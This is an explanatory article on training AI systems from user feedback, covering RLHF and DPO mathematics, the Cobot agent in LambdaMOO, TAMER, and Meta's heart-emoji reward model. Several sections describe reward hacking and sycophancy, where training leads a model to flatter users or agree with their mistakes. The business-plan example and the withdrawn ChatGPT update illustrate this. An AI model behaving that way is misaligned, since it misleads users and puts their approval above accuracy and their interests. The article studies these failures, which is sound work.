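# Training AI systems on their users' feedback and stated values: how it works and how it goes wrong

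## How users can shape a system that keeps learning

Training an AI system on user feedback means changing how it behaves based on what its users do with it and tell it. Search engines and recommender systems have done this for decades by giving higher rankings to the links and films that people choose. Developers now also do it with language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a text continues, and with the assistants built on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These assistants keep changing after release. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out (business accounts are out by default). Anyone who chats with it on a personal account may therefore help shape a later version.

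User feedback is any signal from a system's users that someone uses to change the system. It differs from the ratings of annotators, whom a company pays to compare or score outputs, usually following written guidelines. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, for instance with a thumbs-up or a typed correction. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as when a user keeps an edit or rephrases a question. Users can also make value statements about how the system should behave or what matters to them.

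Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but asking for it interrupts people, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback already present in chat logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted the user messages in a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) treats mouse and eye movements as feedback too, using 1,336 exchanges with 59 online workers.

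### The feedback loop

A system's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next, such as writing a reply, recommending a film or editing a file. Users react to what the system does, and the developer turns their reactions into a training signal, usually a number. Training then adjusts the policy to make outputs that received high numbers more likely. Users react to the changed system, and the developer uses those reactions as data for the next round of training.

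*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as files and a terminal. After each of the agent's turns, a second model, the judge, reads what the agent did and what came next, such as the user's reply or an error message. The judge votes several times on whether the turn went well (+1, −1 or 0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. A turn counts against the agent if the user repeats the question and in its favor if the user says "that worked". If a reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a hint, and training shifts the agent's word choices toward those it would have made if given the hint. In the experiments with personal agents, a training step followed every 16 samples. The agent keeps serving users during training,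 so it can be noticeably different by a user's tenth session.

The feedback loop relies on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what one wants. Thumbs and hearts are easy to count, but nobody can directly count how often a chatbot did someone some good. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) present such reactions as practical stand-ins for user satisfaction, which they do not claim to optimise directly. A gap between proxy and target matters more in a loop than in a one-off survey, because each update changes what users see and therefore what they can rate. If an update puts some people off, they may leave, and the next round of feedback comes from those who stayed.

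### Three places to store a change

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The assistant should learn something from this, but which users the lesson affects depends on where the developer stores it.

An assistant can save something a user tells it, such as that they are vegan, as a note. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a feature that keeps preferences and details from a user's chats and uses them in later replies. The note is extra text for the model to read, and saving it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A wrong note affects one person, who can check a summary of what the assistant remembers, though it may leave details out, and correct or delete the note. On personal accounts with the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, however, OpenAI may also train its models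 on chats and remembered information, so the remark about being vegan can be both saved as a note and used in training.

The developer can also adapt a model to one user. Keeping a full copy of a large model for each person would be too expensive, so engineers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of a model everyone shares. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) describes adapters as what makes one model per user practical. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that on a movie-tagging task, an adapter trained on the user's own history raised accuracy by 12.7 points, from 36.1% to 48.8%. An adapter trained on somebody else's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from using the individual's own data. But movie tagging was the exception among seven tasks, and results on most of them changed very little. Even on movie tagging,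 the average gain per user was only 3.0 points, because the people with the most queries gained the most. An adapter, like a note, affects only the one user, but nobody can read through it and delete a line as they could with a note.

The developer can instead retrain the shared model, which gives everyone the new behaviour, including people who never rated anything and people who would have rated the other way. How much this matters depends on how much users' tastes differ. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that only 9% of users prefer shorter responses, so a shared change toward longer ones would suit most people. But it also estimates that 46% dislike emoji, although the average user likes them, so a shared model that learns to add emoji would get worse for nearly half its users.

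In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the source of the vegan pasta example, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tried to measure how much feedback belongs in the shared model. They extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations and used a language model to classify whether each should apply to every future user with the same question. The model put 47.9% in that category, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. By this measure, roughly half of users' complaints and corrections are specific to the person who made them.

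Wang and colleagues compared all three kinds of storage in one experiment, with language models playing the users: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted warm comments. They counted how many sessions it took before the agent met a user's preference unprompted three times in a row. Two memory systems took about 15 sessions on average, as did models trained separately for each user. A single model trained on all three users took about 10. This is only weak evidence for sharing a model, because the simulated users brought different tasks and the model never had to choose between their preferences on the same request, as it would with users who disagree about emoji.

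### The case for letting users steer

Most of this shaping happens without users intending it. Some researchers propose that users should steer the process knowingly. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) want alignment, the work of making a system act according to human values, to continue during use, with users contributing actively rather than only supplying data. People defend such proposals with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The performance argument is that the system would serve its users better. The legitimacy argument is that users are entitled to a say whether or not the system gets better. Experiments can support the performance argument but cannot establish that users have this entitlement.

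Three of the usual arguments concern performance. The first is that annotators do not represent users. Han and colleagues argue that training on annotators' ratings assumes the two groups want the same things, and that this assumption fails once a product reaches people with very different goals and values. Jin and colleagues add that annotators judge isolated questions outside any real conversation. On a scale of how much requests differ from one another, they scored real conversations at 0.865 and two widely used sets of annotated data at 0.751 and 0.848. The margin over the higher-scoring set is small, and because the scale measures variety of subject matter, it does not show that users' values differ from annotators'.

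Users' needs also change after a model is released. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Rating guidelines written before such a shift cannot cover it, but feedback from current use at least comes from conversations that reflect it.

Another argument for involving users is that they know their own situation. Arzberger and colleagues asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of moments when a language model's answer did not fit, and then work out in workshops which of their values had been at stake. The participants mostly recorded unexpected responses and breakdowns in a task or in social expectations, and seldom anything they would call an ethical violation. An outside annotator would have trouble spotting many of these problems. But the group was small,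 the organisers recruited participants through their academic networks, and the study did not test whether acting on the diaries would improve a model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty replies with and without access to the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model resolved the issue 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model did so 53% and 26% of the time. These figures are less reliable than they look because a judge model decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts on real conversations matched human ones poorly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A second test, in which the researchers planted known errors in good answers and simulated the feedback, was more reliable because the judge's agreement with humans was high (0.81). In that test, feedback raised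 the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Liu and colleagues had earlier found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the automated judges common in such comparisons. When the large model had fixed a real user's problem only with the help of the feedback, a strong judge model preferred the corrected version just 34% of the time. If they are right, feedback is more useful than these comparisons suggest.

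The remaining argument, that those affected should have a say, can rest on either results or legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish the two versions. The version based on results holds that people know best what is good for them, or that large groups judge more reliably than a few experts. The legitimacy version holds that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove the others wrong, so whoever sets the rules of an AI system imposes values on people who reject them. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that whether this coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. A user who can switch to another assistant or walk to the shop is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket, but if everyone has to shop through the one assistant, users have good grounds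 to complain of coercion.

They also see problems with the democratic remedy. Any voting or deliberation procedure rests on assumptions that some participants could reasonably reject, and what everyone agrees on may not be enough to govern a system. They favour a mix of expert and public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play. It can apply the designers' own views to cases they have no time to judge themselves. It can be evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks. Or it can carry authority, which gives designers a reason to comply even where they disagree. Coyne argues that authority requires the raters to be a random or representative group and probably also requires the designers to have agreed to be bound. Thumbs-up ratings from whichever users choose to give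 them meet neither condition. A company may therefore have excellent reasons to train on these ratings to improve performance, but it cannot claim on that basis that its users decided how the system behaves.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing" and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Rating replies for a company looks most like work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that adding up feedback cannot answer the questions of oversight and representation that democratic control raises. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) aims to improve feedback tools but treats them as only a first step, and it recommends open comments alongside fixed categories.

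Both grounds depend on value identification, which means working out what a person or group values from their feedback, behaviour and statements. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for finding which values are relevant in a society. Estimating how each member ranks those values and combining the rankings are later steps. Ratings alone are not enough under either definition, because a thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply but not why.

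### From ratings to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. A chess program gets its score from the game. Conversation has no built-in score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls learned preference models. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that predicts how people would rate a reply, even one nobody has rated. The reward model then scores the language model's attempts during training.

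A standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of the mathematics below. If reply $a$ has reward $r(a)$ and reply $b$ has reward $r(b)$, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

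Only the difference between the two rewards matters. When the rewards are equal, raters split evenly, and when $a$'s reward is one point higher, they prefer $a$ about 73% of the time.

Training the language model to get the highest reward and nothing else would go badly. The reward model is accurate only for replies resembling those it learned from, and a policy that wanders far from them can find odd outputs that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. For a prompt $x$ and replies $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

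$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$: the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of change, so a small $\beta$ lets the reward have its way. The problem has an exact solution,

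$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

In an invented example, a user shows an assistant a mediocre business plan. The starting model gives a candid reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model, trained on ratings, scores flattery one point higher. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$.

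| $\beta$ | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy stops at 45% flattering replies because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. If a flattering reply has a reward of 1 and a candid one has a reward of 0, the starting model's objective is 0.10 and the optimum is about 0.25. Flattering every time would give the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.15, for a total of $-0.15$. At $\beta = 0.25$ the penalty for the same change is half as large, and the policy flatters most of the time.

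A modest preference in the ratings can become the model's dominant behaviour. A one-point lead for the flattering reply means that raters still chose the candid reply in 27 of 100 comparisons, yet with $\beta = 0.25$ the model gives candid replies only 14% of the time, down from 90%. A weaker preference can have the same effect if the penalty is smaller. If raters prefer flattery by just 60 to 40, a $\beta$ of 0.1 again makes about 86% of replies flattering. This behaviour is called sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. The public encountered it in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

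RLHF belongs to a wider family of methods, preference tuning, which adjust a language model so that the outputs people favoured become likelier than those they did not. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many members of the family do without a separate reward model and work directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues obtained by solving the formula above for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model. From a set $D$ of comparisons, each with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises

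$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The first logarithm measures how much likelier the preferred reply has become since training began, the second does the same for the rejected reply, and training widens the gap between them. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly affect the update most. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum. If raters choose flattery in 73% of comparisons and $\beta$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model flatters 45% of the time, as before.

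Reward models sometimes favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates made agreement with the error more common on those questions and rarer on the others, which were the majority.

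They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making such replies more frequent. In the business-plan example, a penalty of one point would hold flattery at 10%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement can be as subtle as a selective choice of facts, so a model may learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses.

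Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the lean toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour the reply that agrees with it. A company that pays annotators can have someone else rate the replies, but when it trains on thumbs-up from its users, the rater is almost always the person who asked.

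## Cobot, an agent trained by the residents of an online community

In May 2000 a group that included researchers at AT&T Labs let the users of an online chat room train a software agent called Cobot by rewarding and punishing it. Cobot spoke to the whole room rather than to one person, as a chatbot does, so anyone present could rate its remarks, and it had to suit several raters at once. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) describes the first five months of training. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gives a longer account that also covers how the users received the agent.

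LambdaMOO is a text-only world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between rooms and talk to whoever is there. They also act by typing verbs. If someone types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that this person comforts Buster. Cobot connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public place that usually held five to twenty people.

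Cobot had been in the community since September 1999. It counted who did what to whom, and on request it told people whom they interacted with most or who behaved like them. It could also chat, by matching words in a remark to sentences in documents such as the script of *Planet of the Apes*. With few exceptions, it spoke only when someone addressed it. Its makers wanted it to start interactions on its own, but they thought any handwritten rule for when a remark would be welcome would be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they used reinforcement learning instead.

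### Nine actions and two commands

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet") or introduce two users it had never seen interact. Four actions changed the subject. Cobot could announce that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or recite a sentence from the sports or politics section of the *Boston Globe*. The last two actions started a roll call, a word game the community played. Someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might call out "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who agreed would join in. Cobot based one kind of roll call on a noun from recent conversation and the other on a verb phrase.

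Anyone could respond with the commands "reward" and "punish", which gave Cobot a positive or a negative number. Cobot credited this feedback to its most recent action. Its makers also counted some verbs that residents already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave these implicit signals less weight than the explicit commands.

The feedback was noisy. Cobot still answered questions and chatted during the experiment, and some users rewarded or punished it for its replies. The program then credited this feedback to an unrelated roll call or news item. Cobot also published a ranking of its favourite "playmates", the people who interacted with it most, and residents competed for a higher place. A hug given to climb the ranking would still have counted as mild praise.

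### A separate policy for each user

Cobot kept a separate set of weights for each user instead of learning one policy for the whole community. Each weight linked a feature of the situation to one of the nine actions, and a positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present. The features included how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were in the room and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. One feature was always on, and its weights captured what the user liked regardless of circumstances. All weights started at zero, so Cobot began by choosing actions at random.

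Isbell and colleagues chose this design for three reasons. First, people enjoyed different things, so Cobot had to take account of who was present. Second, it had to learn quickly, because it received fewer than 700 training examples a month and people would stop training an agent that did not visibly respond. A single policy would have had to represent which of some 250 people were present, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Third, the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to give far more feedback than everyone else and did not want them to dominate. The drawback is that Cobot learns nothing about one user from another's feedback.

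When several people were in the room, Cobot acted on a mixture of their policies. For the details its makers refer to Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system with a dial on which each resident can reward it. Nobody can say whether one person's 2 means the same as another's 1, and someone who habitually gives rewards twice as large should not get twice the control. Adding up the rewards would give them exactly that. Shelton's method gives each person present a fixed budget of influence instead. If the agent observes situation $x$, the probability that it takes action $a$ is

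$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\, v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}, \qquad \sum_a v_s(x,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_x \alpha_s(x) = 1.$$

The sums over $s$ include only the people present. The vote $v_s(x,a)$ is the share of person $s$'s support that goes to action $a$, and $\alpha_s(x)$ is the part of their budget allotted to situation $x$. They can allot more to the situations they care most about, but this leaves less for the others.

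The votes must change as people come and go. Suppose Ann always wants action 1, while Ben wants an even mix of actions 1 and 2. If they have equal influence, Ben gets his mix when his whole vote goes to action 2. If Ann then leaves and the system keeps Ben's vote, it will take action 2 every time instead of the mix he wants. Shelton's algorithm therefore stores an estimate of each person's preferences and recalculates the votes for whoever is there. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Shelton tested the method on small simulated problems, where the policy adapted without further training when one source of reward disappeared.

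### Five months in the Living Room

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Only 3,171 of them, one in twenty, drew any reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One resident, whom the makers call User M, gave it 594 times, almost a fifth of the total.

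For most users the learned policy stayed close to random choice, because they had given too little feedback to reveal a preference or had no consistent one. For User M, Cobot learned to choose one of the two roll calls with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 if it had chosen randomly among its nine actions. For User S, who gave feedback 69 times, it learned to comment on the state of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. Cobot's behaviour shifted toward these preferences when M or S came in, and its choice of actions became more uniform when they left.

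Mixing limits M's influence. If M is alone with Cobot, 99% of Cobot's actions are roll calls. If nine people whose policies are still random are also there, a simple average gives 30%. A single policy trained on everyone's feedback would have drawn much of its data from M and could have kept producing extra roll calls when M was away.

Some users' preferences depended on the situation, and Cobot learned this. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated itself. User P followed Cobot to the room where it was generally alone, trained it there, and seemed to want different things from it than in the Living Room.

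These results show that the learning algorithm worked. The makers compared the policy for M with the feedback that had produced it and found that the two ranked the actions almost identically. They did not ask M whether Cobot had become better company or measure what the rest of the room thought of the roll calls. Isbell and colleagues do report that some residents complained that Cobot cluttered the conversation and changed how people behaved in the Living Room, though these complaints concerned Cobot as a whole. Before the launch, the makers had used a private room to tune how often it spoke. Residents could also silence it for a while, and a group of regulars could tell it to ignore a particular person. These controls were another channel of user feedback, but they took effect at once and needed no learning.

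### Why the average reward fell

A rise in average reward is the usual evidence that reinforcement learning is working. Cobot's average reward fell, even as its policies for M and S came to match what those two users rewarded. People gave less feedback overall, with fewer punishments as well as fewer rewards. If they had only become more critical, punishments would have replaced rewards and the total could have stayed the same.

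Isbell and colleagues think that satisfied trainers stopped giving feedback. Once Cobot behaved as they wished, they had no reason to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The evidence is that M and S, who both had strong preferences and got an agent that followed those preferences, gave feedback less often as the experiment went on. Isbell and colleagues also think that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO's residents valued novelty, and features that delighted them at first often became irritating. If Cobot's own repetition caused some of that change, it was an example of preference shift, in which a system changes what its users want.

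The evidence for silence comes mainly from two people, and the evidence for drift is the makers' experience of the community rather than measurements. Cobot's makers do not report whether M and S kept visiting as often, and fewer visits would also mean less feedback. The novelty of training Cobot may also have worn off. Whichever explanation is right, the average reward did not track how well Cobot had learned its trainers' preferences.

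The same problem affects any developer who measures success by the amount of praise. Suppose people praise an assistant in one conversation out of ten while it is learning their habits, and in one out of fifty once it has learned them. Praise per conversation drops by 80% even though the assistant now serves everyone better. A developer watching only that number would conclude that the updates had done harm and might reverse them. Praise could also rise without any improvement in the assistant, because many new users had arrived who were still in the habit of rating. Comparing two versions over the same weeks would control for a general decline in rating, but it could still favour whichever version felt newer.

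People can even give more feedback because a system gets worse. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train a program to play Tetris. In one version, the program began choosing moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer gave less feedback. People then gave feedback more often, though it was unclear whether this helped the program learn to play better. A developer who rewarded a system for the amount of feedback it received could therefore end up training it to make mistakes.

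Silence also causes errors in the learning algorithm. A standard reinforcement learner records a zero when it receives no reward. If a trainer praises an action ten times with a score of 1 and then, being content, says nothing the next ten times, the action's average falls to 0.5 even though the trainer's opinion of it has not changed.

### Predicting the trainer's feedback

Peter Stone, one of Cobot's makers, later worked on TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a method that treats silence differently (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*). A TAMER agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts what feedback the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. This function is similar to the reward models later used for chatbots, but it is fitted to a single person's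 feedback. When feedback $h$ arrives, the algorithm corrects the prediction in proportion to the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$. When none arrives, it leaves the prediction unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped out of satisfaction. In the example above, the prediction would stay near 1.

TAMER also treats a reward as a judgement on the last action or the last few. The theory is that a person who approves of a move has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. For fast tasks, the algorithm spreads each reward over the preceding fractions of a second to allow for human reaction time.

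Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 rows per game. Some programs that learned without a human trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of rows per game, but they learned nothing in their first 100 to 500 games. In a second task, driving a simulated car out of a valley, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

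Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. This fits the account of Cobot's silent trainers, but the Tetris trainers said they did not think they could make the agent play any better. People may stop because they are satisfied or because they have given up, and a log of their feedback looks the same in both cases. In some later experiments, Knox and Stone departed from their rule about silence and updated the model on silent steps too.

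### What people mean by a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The trainers could only send Sophie a number between −1 and 1, by dragging the mouse, and click on an object to show what the number referred to. All but one of the trainers succeeded.

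On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most people already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so Sophie's improvement does not explain the imbalance. Some trainers said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing Sophie because it showed no immediate reaction.

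People also used rewards to encourage actions that Sophie had not taken yet. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet completed any correct step of the recipe, so the reward made sense only as a hint to pick the object up. The algorithm applied every reward to what Sophie had just done, so it reinforced the wrong action. Similarly, a resident who hugged Cobot in the hope of a roll call would have reinforced whatever it had said last.

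Thomaz and colleagues found that rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected feedback to decline, citing Cobot. Their trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, while Cobot received feedback on one action in twenty. In interviews, people said they gave more once they realised their feedback was helping. The circumstances were very different, since these trainers had a single task with a clear end and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie did. The two findings are compatible if people give more feedback while they can see it working and less once the job seems done, but neither study tested this.

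Later experiments confirmed the tendency toward praise and showed that it can do harm. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied past data from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Of these, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten rows a game gave more praise than punishment.

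Generous praise is a problem for an agent that adds up future rewards. Such an agent tries to maximise

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a trainer's praise averages 0.5 per step and the agent's task is to reach a goal 19 steps away, after which the rewards stop. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking straight to the goal is worth about 9, while walking in circles forever is worth 50. The trainer would have to give an enormous bonus at the goal to make finishing worthwhile. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value used for Cobot, both are worth about 1.7. With $\gamma = 0$, as in TAMER, only the reward for the next step counts, and praise for going the right way is enough.

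Knox and Stone tested this with models of 19 people's feedback on the car task. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models produced agents with the worst possible score, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. Because the 19 people had trained agents that considered only immediate reward, Knox and Stone then had new trainers teach a robot to cross a small maze at various values of $\gamma$. Success again fell as $\gamma$ rose. It recovered when the researchers sent the robot back to the start after each success and kept counting future rewards, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise.

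The maze experiment also revised the claim that people are generous by nature. Two-thirds of the trainers gave more praise than punishment, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ and above most gave more punishment. This may be partly because people adapted to an agent that responded poorly to praise. One trainer at $\gamma = 0.9$ reported that only punishment seemed to work.

What people know and see while training an agent can also affect the training, though it doesn't always. Knox and colleagues told 27 students that they were teaching a Tetris agent and 30 others that they were criticising a recording, but the two groups gave feedback about equally often and their agents learned about equally well. Li, Hung and colleagues redesigned the training screen to show information such as the agent's past performance, which changed both the amount of feedback and the results. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on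 Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) found that a robot's errors change how people teach, whether they must choose from fixed options or can teach as they like.

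## Meta's chatbot and the heart emoji

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on about one message in a thousand, whereas Cobot's users rewarded or punished about one action in twenty. With enough users, even the lower rate supplies plenty of training data. Han and colleagues describe how they used this data, from choosing the signal to testing the result on the public, and call the method reinforcement learning from user feedback. Meta (2023) announced a talk on the method's role in the company's AI agents almost two years before the study came out.

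### Why hearts

Users leave a heart by pressing and holding a message and picking the emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention as their long-term measure, counting a new user as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-point rise in a user's first-day share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

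The relationship is weak. If half of all new users stay, 8% higher odds means that 52% do, and that increase goes with a 10-point rise in the rate of hearts, which is a hundred times the usual rate. The relationship also doesn't show that hearts, or the replies that received them, satisfied anyone. Someone who comes to a chatbot for company may give more hearts and return more often however it replies. The analysis controlled for how many prompts and image requests a person sent on the first day, but that would not remove differences in temperament or purpose.

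Retention is a proxy for satisfaction, and possibly a poor one. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained social use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and may exist because lonely people turn to chatbots more. But a company that measured success by retention would have counted these users as successes.

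### Learning from one message in a thousand

Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply gets a heart. They started from a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, and trained it on a million examples. Each example contained a conversation, the reply that followed, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. Users left hearts on only about one reply in 1,000, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the trained model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

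Adding positive examples gives the model more to learn from but doesn't change which replies people put hearts on. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

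The label 0 causes a further problem, because it treats every unmarked message as a failure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the observed signal as a product,

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T,$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the reply and $T$ is 1 if the user is moved to react at all. A heart requires both. In an invented example, a correct factual answer pleases 90% of readers, and one in 2,000 of those leaves a heart. A warm goodbye pleases only 60%, but one in 300 of those leaves a heart. The answer then earns 45 hearts per 100,000 messages and the goodbye earns 200. A reward model that predicts hearts accurately will score the goodbye more than four times as high, although fewer people liked it.

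Wang and colleagues propose estimating the two factors separately. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimates are right, but the hearts alone aren't enough to check the estimates, because an answer that pleases 45% of readers, one in 1,000 of whom reacts, also earns 45 hearts. They tested the method on public rating data with simulated silences, not on logs from a real product.

The direction of the skew depends on what users can express. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose feedback implied a quality of 34% when the corrected estimate was 83%, and explains that users respond far more often when something goes wrong. Users can't complain with a heart emoji, so hearts over-represent warm moments.

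People also seldom give a heart to a chatbot for declining a request, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data but saw little improvement, so they left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

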